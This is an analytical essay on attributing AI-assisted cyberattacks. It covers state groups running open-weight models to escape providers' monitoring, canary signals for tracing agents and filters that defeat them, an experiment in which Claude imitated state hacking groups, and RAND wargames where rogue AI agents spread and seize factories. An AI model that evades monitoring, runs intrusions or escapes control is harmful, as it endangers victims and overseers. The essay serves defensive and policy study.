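Attackers have already tried the fourth option. A Chinese espionage group called UNC6508, which steals medical, military and AI research from North American institutions, broke into cloud systems and installed open-weight models there. ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news report on Google's findings, explains that this gave the group free use of the victims' expensive computers and bypassed the monitoring built into commercial models. Google found Exploit_agent connected to both leading hosted models and models running locally. The model companies could trace the access keys on its server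 to the accounts behind them, but the keys may be stolen, and they cover only the hosted part of the work.

### How long the prompts will be there to find

Attackers have a reason to keep using hosted models as long as those are better than open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are not, so this is also a rough measure of how far open-weight models lag. The UK's AI Security Institute put that lag at four to eight months in December 2025.

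If those figures still hold, open-weight models had matched the version of Claude that GTG-1002 used in September 2025 by about April 2026 at the average gap, or by November 2026 at the longest. A group repeating the campaign today could probably do so without leaving any prompts in Anthropic's records. For Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released in April 2026, the same calculation gives November 2026 at the average gap and June 2027 at the longest.

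These dates are rough because Epoch AI measures general ability, and open-weight models may be further behind in hacking, or closer. Developers may also stop publishing the weights of their best models. But the estimates show that the evidence will not disappear all at once. Model companies will stop seeing attacks of any given difficulty after some months, while they continue to see attacks that need the newest models.

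States can stop using hosted models more easily than other attackers can. Help Net Security reports that Google's analysts said the price of good models and powerful computers is one of the main barriers for attackers, but an intelligence service can pay for its own hardware. Model companies may then end up with good records on criminals but poor ones on governments, whose operations are the most likely to cause an international crisis.

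Not every intelligence service has been so careful. In 2026 another China-linked group was still using Gemini to design an automated attack framework, and Google could watch the attempt and shut down the group's accounts.

The PaperCut attack shows how a product's name can mislead an investigator. The attacker used OpenAI's Codex to give the model its tools, but the model itself came from DeepSeek, so OpenAI would not normally see the prompts. If the attacker rented the model from a hosting service, that service would have the prompts, but if he ran it himself, only he would have them.

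### Noisy attacks and common tools

Automated attacks may well be easier to trace. Google found that today's frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They send a lot of traffic and leave recognisable identifiers and traces in code, which help defenders notice them. Google has written detection rules for ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A system that makes thousands of attempts also has more chances to make the kind of mistake that Rid and Buchanan count on.

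But noticing an attack is easier than attributing it. A defender who finds a trace of ARTEX learns which program the attacker used, but criminals and suspected Chinese spies both use programs of this kind. Unlike the code that linked Duqu to Stuxnet, ARTEX is available to anyone, so finding it in two intrusions is weak evidence that the same people were behind both.

Automation can also weaken clues based on timing. Working hours pointed to the Chinese officers indicted in 2014, but a system like exploit_agent can run day and night. It starts work when a software maker publishes a fix, so the timing of its attacks reflects the software maker's schedule more than the operator's. GTG-1002 still needed people to approve several steps, and those approvals would leave some trace of their working hours.

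Even the internet address behind an attack may point to an innocent party. In 2026, a suspected criminal broke into a company's cloud servers and used them to run AI agents that stole thousands of passwords from other organisations in less than six hours. The traffic came from the hacked company's addresses, and the agents kept changing addresses without human help.

In other ways AI agents leave better evidence than older malware did, because operators often write the agents' instructions in ordinary language. On another exposed server, Google found an automated system for collecting passwords and keys, along with files containing the agents' instructions, background knowledge and memory. Such files can show what the operator wanted, which investigators otherwise have to guess. They would be especially valuable in a crisis, when a government needs to know whether an intruder came to spy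 or to prepare an attack.

Investigators can't count on finding such systems. Google learned of this system and of exploit_agent because their operators had left servers open to the internet, and more careful operators would not appear in its report. Google also expects attacks to become stealthier as the models improve. AI also gives defenders more false leads to check. After a software maker fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on October 21, hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared online. Most did not work, but analysts had to test each one.

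### Marking what the agent reads

Finding the right records is a problem even when they exist. The victim sees an attack but not the account behind it, while the model company sees the account but may not know that an attack is under way. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes to connect the two with canaries, distinctive signals that an investigator plants where the agent will read them. The procedure has four steps:

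1. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, secretly picks several signals and places them in material that the agent is expected to read.
2. The authority notes when the agent reads the material.
3. It sends the signals and a narrow time window to a model company, which searches its logs for requests that contain enough of them.
4. If there is a match, the company identifies the session and the account. It can then warn the customer, suspend the account, or hand over the customer's details if the law requires it.

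The simplest canary is an unusual string of characters, such as an invented reference number in a support message. It appears word for word in the company's log, and tests on real agents almost always detected it when the operator was not trying to hide. An attacker can defeat it with a filter that rewords all incoming text before it reaches the model.

For such attackers the paper proposes semantic canaries, which rely on meaning instead of exact words. On a web page, the canary might be a particular combination of subject, page type, layout and style. A filter can reword the page, but if it removes those features, the agent can no longer identify the page and do its job. An attacker who wants to avoid being traced must therefore accept a less effective agent. In the paper's experiments, semantic canaries survived attempts to disguise them.

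The proposal would help most with the large number of ordinary incidents. According to the paper, existing methods are good enough for individual cases but too slow for thousands of them. In a crisis between states, a government would put all its investigators on one case, so the benefit would be speed. Saving a few hours could matter a great deal if officials were already discussing retaliation. The method could also trace an agent that had attacked someone without its owner intending it.

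It has several limits, some of which the paper states:

- It does not cover models that the operators run on their own machines. Such models are already good enough for some attacks.
- The canary must be in place while the agent is still reading. An attack that takes 26 seconds leaves no time to plant one, so defenders would have to prepare decoy material in advance.
- The result is an account, which may be stolen. Even a genuine account does not show whether its holder was working for a government.
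- The model company has to keep logs and search them honestly.

The last condition would be hard to meet in a dispute between states. If American investigators suspected a Chinese group of using a model hosted in China, they would have to send their canaries to a Chinese company and trust it to search its logs, report the result truthfully and keep the request secret from the group.

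## An experiment in imitating state hackers

When no model company has the prompts, or the company that has them will not share them, investigators rely more on the attack itself, looking for signs of how a known threat group operates. But one group can copy another's methods, and hackers were already doing so before AI could help them.

### The forged clue at the 2018 Winter Olympics

On February 9, 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer hit the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It wiped data and disabled computers. According to Daily Sabah (2020), it also took down internet access and disrupted broadcast feeds.

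Analysts soon found signs pointing to three different countries. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Intezer had found links to China. The Russian security company Kaspersky had found signs of both Lazarus, a North Korean state group, and APT28, a group widely believed to work for Russia. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, warned that this odd mixture might be a false flag meant to confuse researchers.

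The strongest clue pointed to North Korea. Programs built with Microsoft's tools usually contain a "Rich header", a hidden record of which tools produced the program and how many parts each one made. The header in the component of Olympic Destroyer that erased files was identical to one in older Lazarus malware. Security Affairs reported that Kaspersky called this a "100% match" and had never seen the same header in any other file, harmless or malicious. This clue was far more specific than the Russian comments in exploit_agent's files.

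Kaspersky's researchers noticed the match on February 13 but did not announce it, because it "seemed too good to be true", as they later wrote on Securelist, the company's research site. They then checked the header against the program it was supposed to describe, and found that somebody had copied the header from Lazarus malware. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out, and its start-up code could only have come from the 2010 version.

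The researchers also found a second copy of the file-erasing component, with a genuine header. The copy's timestamp was less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. The attackers had apparently been in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header.

Kamluk, one of the Kaspersky researchers, said he was certain that the attackers had planted the false fingerprint but that he did not know who they were, SBS reported. Some people already suspected Russia because the Olympic authorities had banned its team over doping, according to Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags*.

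London and Washington made no public accusations for another two and a half years. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Analysts call this unit Sandworm. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that the officers mimicked Lazarus malware as a false flag, and that two of them wrote parts of Olympic Destroyer. The department's announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), notes that the law presumes them innocent. Moscow has repeatedly denied such allegations.

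Little of the indictment is about the style of the malware. Prosecutors described servers that the officers had used against several victims, email accounts in false names, and the dates when particular officers researched their targets and wrote deceptive emails. They thanked Google, Facebook, Twitter, Cisco and British intelligence, among others, for their help. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) put the probability that Unit 74455 was responsible at 95% or more. So the skilled forgery may have delayed the accusation, but it did not prevent it.

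### One model, five state groups

The Olympic forgers knew about a file structure that Microsoft has never documented. *Synthetic APTs*, published in June 2026, investigates whether AI lets people without such skill imitate state hackers. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the term analysts use for a skilled group that attacks over a long period.

Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five groups in turn: APT28, APT29 and Sandworm from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus from North Korea. For each group they wrote a profile a few pages long, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques analysts have seen each group use. On a given network, the rest of the model's instructions were the same for all five groups.

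The agents attacked two simulated networks. One represented a technology company with about 20 computers. The other was a military exercise with about 15 computers, in which a healthcare provider and a government agency had separate, well-divided networks. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare before each attack, which lasted about five and a half hours. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics. Each combination of group, network and defender ran once, for a total of 20 runs.

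The table shows how many computers the attacker took over in each run. The last column gives the share of techniques observed on the business network that also appear in the group's official profile.

| Group imitated | Business network, Opus defending | Business network, alias2-mini defending | Military network, Opus defending | Military network, alias2-mini defending | Match with own profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
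| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 71% |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 64% |
| Sandworm | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 55% |

The paper counts all ten runs on the business network as compromises and none of the ten on the military network. Two of these verdicts are debatable. The paper defines a compromise as taking at least three computers or gaining control of the domain, the system that manages a network's accounts. The Sandworm agent took two computers on each network without gaining control of the domain. The authors called the business network result a compromise and the military network result a marginal defence, because the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended.

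Counting both runs the same way would not change the general pattern that the network's layout affected the outcome much more than the group the model was imitating did. The layout also determined how much imitation could be seen, because agents could show a group's particular habits only after getting well inside, which they managed only on the business network. On the military network, most agents got no further than scanning for weaknesses and trying passwords, which almost any intruder does.

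### What a match of 55 to 80% means

An 80% match with the profile of a Russian intelligence service doesn't show that an agent imitated it convincingly, because the figure measures only the share of the agent's techniques that are on the group's list. It doesn't count the listed techniques that the agent left out, which were most of them. According to *Synthetic APTs*, the agents used between 4% and 34% of the techniques in a profile that the simulated networks allowed, and the results "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles".

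The match also means little without a comparison to other groups. Real groups share many techniques, because most intruders need to steal passwords and move between computers. An agent could therefore score well against APT28's profile by behaving like any competent intruder. Showing that it imitated APT28 in particular would require much lower scores against other groups' profiles, which the paper does not report.

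By a rough count from the lists in the paper's appendix, about three quarters of the techniques that matched APT28's profile are also on the list for APT29, and about the same share are on the list for APT41, the Chinese group. So at least half of what the APT28 agent did on the business network would match either group. The Lazarus agent matched Lazarus's own profile only slightly better, at 55%.

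Some real imitation is still possible, since the APT28 agent may have matched its own profile better than the others. The authors also noticed that agents behaved differently late in an attack in ways that fitted their profiles. They report similar results for APT28 and APT29 from preliminary tests with another agent system, though that system's developers are among the paper's authors. With only two runs per group on the business network, chance could explain part of the difference. The experiment also had no run without a profile, which would have shown how the model attacks when it is imitating nobody.

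### Good disguises or identical attackers

*Synthetic APTs* concludes that the agents copied the groups well enough to be "plausibly mistaken for the real groups". It also concludes, in some tension with this, that all the agents looked alike. Every run began with the same few techniques, and in eight of the ten business runs the agent took over the defenders' own security software, which none of the profiles told it to do.

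*Synthetic APTs* treats the two findings as compatible, because the agents started out alike and differed later. But the findings imply different dangers. If the disguises are good, investigators may accuse the wrong country. If all AI-run attacks look the same, investigators who rely on an attack's style will have nobody to accuse. The evidence is better for the second danger, which the paper acknowledges when it calls the agents' behaviour "too generic".

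Some of that behaviour might even make an analyst suspicious. The profile of APT29 describes a group that works quietly for months or years, but the agent imitating it on the business network drew attention to itself within hours by repeatedly guessing passwords.

No analyst tried to identify the attackers, and the defending agents only had to stop them, so the experiment did not show that the imitation could deceive anyone. Opus 4.6, the model that carried out the attacks, also wrote the reports on them and labelled the techniques, although a human supervisor checked its work. A better test would mix the simulated attacks with records of real ones and ask experienced analysts to name the group behind each, without telling them which are real. Until somebody does this, the "collapse" of attribution in the paper's subtitle is a prediction.

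Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in the results. It developed the agent system used in every run, and *Synthetic APTs* describes alias2-mini as "served to nation-states and defenders". A dramatic finding about what such a system can do is good publicity for its maker, yet the paper declares no competing interests. The company's interest is a good reason to wait for a test by somebody else, though it does not make the results wrong. Some of them hardly help the company, since its own model lost about twice as many computers on the business network as Opus did.

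### The evidence nobody forged

The agents did not write their own malware, disguise their communications or remove forensic traces, though several of the real groups are known for doing so. *Synthetic APTs* lists these omissions as gaps in the imitation, and the missing behaviors are among the best ways to tell groups apart. Investigators connected Stuxnet to Duqu through code that few people had, and the Olympic forgers put their false clue in the program file because they expected researchers to look there. An agent that copies a public list of techniques is imitating traits that many groups already share.

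The experiment also left out most of the evidence that investigators use besides style. The attacks came from a machine that the researchers provided, so there were no rented servers, payments or accounts to trace. There was also no motive, intercepted call or informant to consider. In the Olympics case, such evidence helped investigators connect the attack to Unit 74455 after the planted header pointed to someone else.

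Each agent's instructions named the group it was imitating, which would have been a further risk for a real attacker. If he used a hosted model, the model company's records would contain a description of the false flag. He could avoid this by running an open-weight model on his own machines, as some attackers already do.

AI may still make code easier to forge. The Olympic forgers mistakenly used a header that did not fit the program and left it out of one copy. An automated system could add the header every time and check it for contradictions. Defenders could also use AI to look for those contradictions. *Synthetic APTs* did not test any of this, so it is unclear whether forgers or defenders would benefit more.

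### How imitation weakens a clue

A fingerprint can lose much of its value even if no analyst is completely fooled. It points strongly to a group only if that group shows it much more often than everyone else does. When imitation gets easier, others show it more often, so it becomes weaker evidence.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that investigators think there is a 50% chance that state A is behind an attack. They then find A's usual style, which appears in 80% of A's attacks and in 4% of attacks by others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the new chance that A is responsible:

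(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.40 / 0.42 ≈ 95%

Now suppose that AI makes the style easy to copy, and it appears in 40% of attacks by others. A's own habits have not changed, but the same clue is much weaker:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 67%

A is still the most likely culprit, but the chance that somebody else did it has risen from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 3. Whether a government should act when it is 67% sure is a separate question.

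The result also depends on what investigators believed before they saw the clue. The table repeats the calculation for three starting points.

| Suspicion of A before the clue | After the clue, if 4% of others' attacks show the style | After the clue, if 40% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 33% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% |
| 80% | 99% | 89% |

When imitation is rare, the clue is strong enough to bring people with very different expectations close to agreement, but when imitation is common, they stay far apart. An official who distrusted A from the start remains nearly certain of A's guilt, while a more sceptical ally thinks A is probably innocent, and both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Easy imitation therefore increases the influence of prior suspicion, which misled Rid and Buchanan's hypothetical Saudi investigators.

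A rise from 4% to 40% would require more than a third of the attacks by others that do not already resemble A's to copy A in particular, even though attackers could choose from more than 140 groups in MITRE's catalogue. There is little sign of this so far. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mainly use language models to gather information, write malware and prepare deceptive messages. It does not list imitating another group among the main uses.

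But an average over all attacks may mislead in a crisis. Somebody who wants to start a conflict between two countries will imitate the one that the victim already suspects. Past records are a poor guide to how likely such imitation is, because they mostly show how often two groups resemble each other by accident. The forged Lazarus header looked almost conclusive by past frequency alone, because Kaspersky had never found that header in anyone else's files.

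The clue would also weaken if A's own hackers switched to the same AI agents as everyone else. If A's old style then appeared in only 50% of its attacks, and still in 40% of attacks by others, finding it would raise the probability that A was responsible from 50% to just 56%.

Other evidence can make up for the loss. Suppose investigators in the 67% case find a server that is ten times as likely to appear in an attack by A as in one by someone else. Their suspicion of A returns to 95%, provided the server is a separate clue and the forger did not choose it to complete the disguise. Such evidence often takes longer to collect than a list of techniques, and some of it comes from secret sources that a government will not reveal to its allies.

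Easy imitation can also help a guilty state. If A carried out the attack, it can claim that somebody used an AI model to copy its methods. Before such models existed, people would have had to believe that an unusually skilled forger was involved. Now A can cite a published experiment to support its claim, whether or not the imitations in it would have fooled anyone.

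## RAND's exercises with officials facing an unknown attacker

In a crisis, a president's advisers may have to recommend a response when they are only two-thirds sure who attacked. RAND has run exercises that put officials and policy analysts in this position. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the most relevant exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025.

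### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first turn, the players learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The attacker is unknown, and the players discuss who it might be, how to respond, and how to prevent another attack.

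The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown.

The table shows who took part. Principals here are senior decision-makers, such as former deputy secretaries of government departments.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
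|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were therefore analysts, and only in the fourth run had every player worked in government. Smith and colleagues do not report the views of officials and analysts separately, so the findings may reflect what analysts think about such crises more than what people who have managed them would do.

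### Three suspects and one question

In every run the players debated who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer:

- If China did it, they considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists did it, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
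- If a rogue AI agent did it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

Two of the three responses call for China's help, so the choice depends mainly on whether China was involved. A government might be able to find that out before it identifies the culprit. For instance, a well-placed source in Beijing could help rule China out without knowing who was responsible.

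But involvement can be hard to define. Even when the players knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, they wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. If a Chinese laboratory had lost control of the agents, China would be both the source of the attack and a partner Washington needed in order to stop it.

How sure the advisers should be before they recommend mobilising depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability that China is guilty, H the harm from holding back if it is guilty, and M the harm from mobilising against it if it is innocent. On average, mobilising does less harm than holding back if:

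p × H > (1 − p) × M, which means M / H < p / (1 − p)

If the advisers are 95% sure China is the attacker, mobilising is the better choice unless wrongly confronting China would be more than 19 times as harmful as wrongly sparing it. At 67%, the threshold falls to about twice as harmful, which a mistaken confrontation between nuclear powers could easily exceed.

The players in all four runs also worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. In the formula, this fear raises H. Suppose M, the harm of wrongly confronting China, is three times H, the harm of wrongly sparing it, so advisers who are 67% sure China is responsible should hold back. If they then come to expect more attacks and H doubles, M is only one and a half times H, and mobilising becomes the better choice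 even though the evidence against China has not changed.

An aggressive response could be non-military, since shutting down networks or power systems at home would also be drastic. Smith and colleagues do not say how many players favoured force.

### Measures that suit any culprit

The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever had attacked. They suggested:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications systems;
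- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

Such measures lower H. If the next attack is likely to do less damage, waiting is less harmful and investigators, who needed a week in the scenario, have more time. Mazarr argues for a resilient society on the same grounds.

Shutting down robots and control systems would be a suitable response whoever the attacker was, but the players doubted that the United States could do it on a large scale. They did not know which of these systems were most at risk. Lacking anything more precise, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also had no estimates of the economic damage that a shutdown would cause.

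Any shutdown would need the help of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. One suggestion was to build in shutdown switches, but players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. Some thought the switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, because an attacker might already control the software.

The players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency, but the risks of doing so depend partly on who attacked. If Washington sent warships to the Taiwan Strait as a warning, Beijing could mistake them for preparations to fight. If the real attacker was a rogue AI, Washington could also lose the cooperation it needed by sending them.

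Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI. In one run, they pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments would also need a secure way to talk. Governments can prepare the channel without deciding who is to blame for an attack, and it would be useful even if China turned out to be responsible.

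Officials can also repair the damage without knowing who caused it. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026), a video about another wargame, describes a war over Taiwan in which American banks, ports and power supplies come under attack. Officials may not know at first who is responsible, or whether some of the failures are coincidences. The researchers want the government to decide in advance what federal agencies may do, so that the agencies can act faster while the cause is still unclear.

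### A rival that closes its security holes

In the Robot Insurgency, doubt about the culprit gave the players a reason to wait. Such doubt seems to have restrained players less in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, published in March 2026. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions held in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. As in the Robot Insurgency, the participants played the Principals Committee.

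The scenario begins when US intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can analyse and write software and fix its flaws. American spies have long used such flaws to get into Chinese networks, and they are now losing that access. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others disrupt Taiwan shortly before a major typhoon.

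The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. China may have ordered the attacks, its AI may have escaped control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

Many players still argued for aggressive measures. They wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it, and some discussed stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which they thought could justify the risk of retaliation. But they had no reliable information about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had progressed, so they could not tell whether China's lead would last.

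The calls for sabotage fit MAIM, but LING MAO's first known effect was to close security holes in China's own networks. A state could therefore alarm a rival by greatly improving its cyberdefences, even if it has not attacked anyone.

Not knowing who was responsible may have mattered less because the sabotage targeted the AI system itself. Disabling LING MAO could look useful whether Beijing had ordered the attacks or lost control of the system. It would be an unprovoked attack only if someone else was responsible, and even then it would remove a capability the players feared. This links the two predictions, because the more a government fears losing its lead, the less it may care who carried out a particular attack.

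Another RAND exercise suggests that the fear of falling behind can have this effect even when there is no attack to attribute. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Across six runs, players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Those more worried about AI safety were more willing to give up some of that advantage for an understanding with China.

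A report on the website The Republic of Agora (2025) describes other crisis exercises, with scenarios involving China and Russia, in which doubt about the attacker kept players from retaliating quickly. One player said they had to "hurry up and wait", taking forceful action while leaving time for attribution.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, first through propaganda and then through physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide on attribution and response in time to be useful, because protest, foreign influence and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They also lacked good ways to coordinate with allies, and RAND recommends joint attribution.

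These differences suggest that doubt about the attacker restrains people less when they think waiting will leave them permanently weaker. They do not show that suddenly losing an AI lead causes escalation, because the scenarios differed in many other ways.

### Three European cabinets

RAND's exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France involved more serving policymakers but a simpler culprit. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute.

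In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has funded and publicly supported the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government can no longer limit the attacks by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

The players knew that criminals were misusing the model, so the main difficulty was deciding how serious the situation was. They had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer told them, though the developer had reasons to play down the risk.

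Their own government's support for FlowGPT also made it harder to act against the company, because doing so meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging what the state regarded as a strategic asset. A government that wants a leading AI company of its own may therefore be slower to restrain it, even when criminals are using its product against the public.

The officials also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. The Robot Insurgency players faced a similar choice over China, but their choice depended on whether China was the attacker.

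The table compares the three sets of exercises.

| | Robot Insurgency | Cyber Surprise | European exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Players | 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials | Analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials | 15 to 20 senior officials per session |
| Main uncertainty | Who attacked | Who attacked, and how capable China's AI was | How serious the crisis was, and how dangerous the model was |
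| Notable response | Incompatible plans for different culprits | Calls for sabotage despite unresolved attribution | Debate over when to declare a crisis and whether to act against a national AI company |

### Why the exercises give no odds of escalation

The exercises are a good way to find out which questions matter to decision-makers. The Robot Insurgency players kept returning to China's role and had no ready-made plan for each suspect, which suggests that a real government would also need to know what China's role was. Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to identify such questions and the capabilities and plans that players wished they had, and they do not claim to have measured how likely escalation is.

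Four runs are too few to show how other groups would respond. People in the same room influence one another, so the exercise provides closer to four observations than 50. If only half of all possible groups would make a particular recommendation, the chance that all four groups made it would still be 1 in 16. The researchers also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

RAND deliberately made the scenario's first turn ambiguous, and its outline already had the US government considering military options against the suspected states. Players' discussion of force is therefore weak evidence that they would have proposed it unprompted. The second turn always revealed that a rogue AI was responsible, because the researchers had chosen to explore the loss of control over AI. If it had sometimes revealed a Chinese attack, holding back might have looked like a mistake. Real AI agents have since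 broken into computer systems without orders, though on a far smaller scale than in the scenario.

All the players were also on the American side, so no team representing Beijing could misread a deployment or retaliate for sabotage. The players did not have to live with the consequences of their decisions, which may have made them bolder than real officials.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) addresses escalation more directly. It introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors in AI might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down. The paper offers only initial observations and hypotheses.

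Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs of the Robot Insurgency may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. The most useful next step would be to give that ability to some groups, chosen at random, and not to others, while keeping everything else the same. RAND would need to record each group's recommendation before revealing the culprit. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports having run hundreds of simulations, so it should be able to find enough groups.

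## Whether uncertain attribution leads to escalation

RAND's exercises show what officials want to know about an unknown attacker, but not whether real governments would hold back or attack the wrong country. Uncertainty about the attacker can lead to either result, and a short calculation shows when to expect each.

### How sure a victim has to be

The weighing of possible mistakes in the Robot Insurgency can be restated as the certainty a victim needs before striking back. With p again the probability of guilt, B the gain from punishing a guilty attacker, and L the loss from hitting an innocent party, striking is better on average than doing nothing if:

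p × B > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (B + L)

The table applies this threshold to the two results from the invented example of a copied hacking style. Investigators in that example were 95% sure of the culprit when imitation was rare and 67% sure when it was common.

| Loss from hitting an innocent party | Certainty needed | Victim who is 95% sure | Victim who is 67% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain (L = B) | 50% | Strikes, and is wrong 1 time in 20 | Strikes, and is wrong 1 time in 3 |
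| 4 times the gain (L = 4B) | 80% | Strikes, and is wrong 1 time in 20 | Holds back |
| 99 times the gain (L = 99B) | 99% | Holds back | Holds back |

When L is four times B, easy imitation weakens deterrence, because an attacker who would otherwise expect punishment expects to escape it. When L equals B, the victim strikes whether or not imitation is easy, but hits an innocent party far more often when it is.

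The harm from retaliating against the wrong country depends heavily on who the suspect is. In the early 2000s, hackers took data on army helicopters, air force flight-planning software and a NASA Mars orbiter from American networks, in a campaign known as Titan Rain. Investigators traced it to internet addresses in China, but Washington did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* puts this down to the difficulty of attribution. A mistaken attack on China, a nuclear power and a major trading partner, would also have done the United States great harm.

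The United States came closer to a mistake in 1998, when it was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. Officials discovered intrusions into military networks that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and at first they blamed Iraq. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that they sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Iraq was much weaker than China, and the United States was already considering attacking it, so L probably looked small.

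B rises with the fear of further attacks, as in the Robot Insurgency. If AI made B four times as large and L stayed the same, a government that started with L = 4B would then have L = B, and its threshold would fall from 80% to 50%. Whether uncertainty restrains governments therefore depends partly on how much damage AI lets attackers do.

### Hiding behind a more aggressive attacker

The value of p depends on both the evidence and how often each suspect attacks, which in turn depends on whether that suspect expects punishment. The rule accounts only for the evidence. Baliga and colleagues study this dependence on expected punishment with a formal model of one defender and several potential attackers.

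At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack at a time, and it attacks if the gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation. The defender then receives a signal, which represents everything it can learn about the attack's origin. The defender can miss an attack, react to one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. It retaliates if the probability that the suspect is innocent is lower than the gain from punishing a guilty suspect. This is the rule above in other notation, with B and L scaled to add up to 1.

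The main result is that one aggressive attacker emboldens the others. Suppose, for example, that states A and C attack equally often, and that nine out of ten attacks by each show its own style while the tenth looks like the other's work. An attack in C's style is then 90% likely to come from C, which is enough for a victim that retaliates when it is at least 80% sure who attacked. If A triples its attacks, more of the attacks in C's style come from A, so the probability that C is guilty falls to 75% and the victim stops retaliating against C. C can now attack with less fear, even though neither its methods nor the victim's forensic skills have changed.

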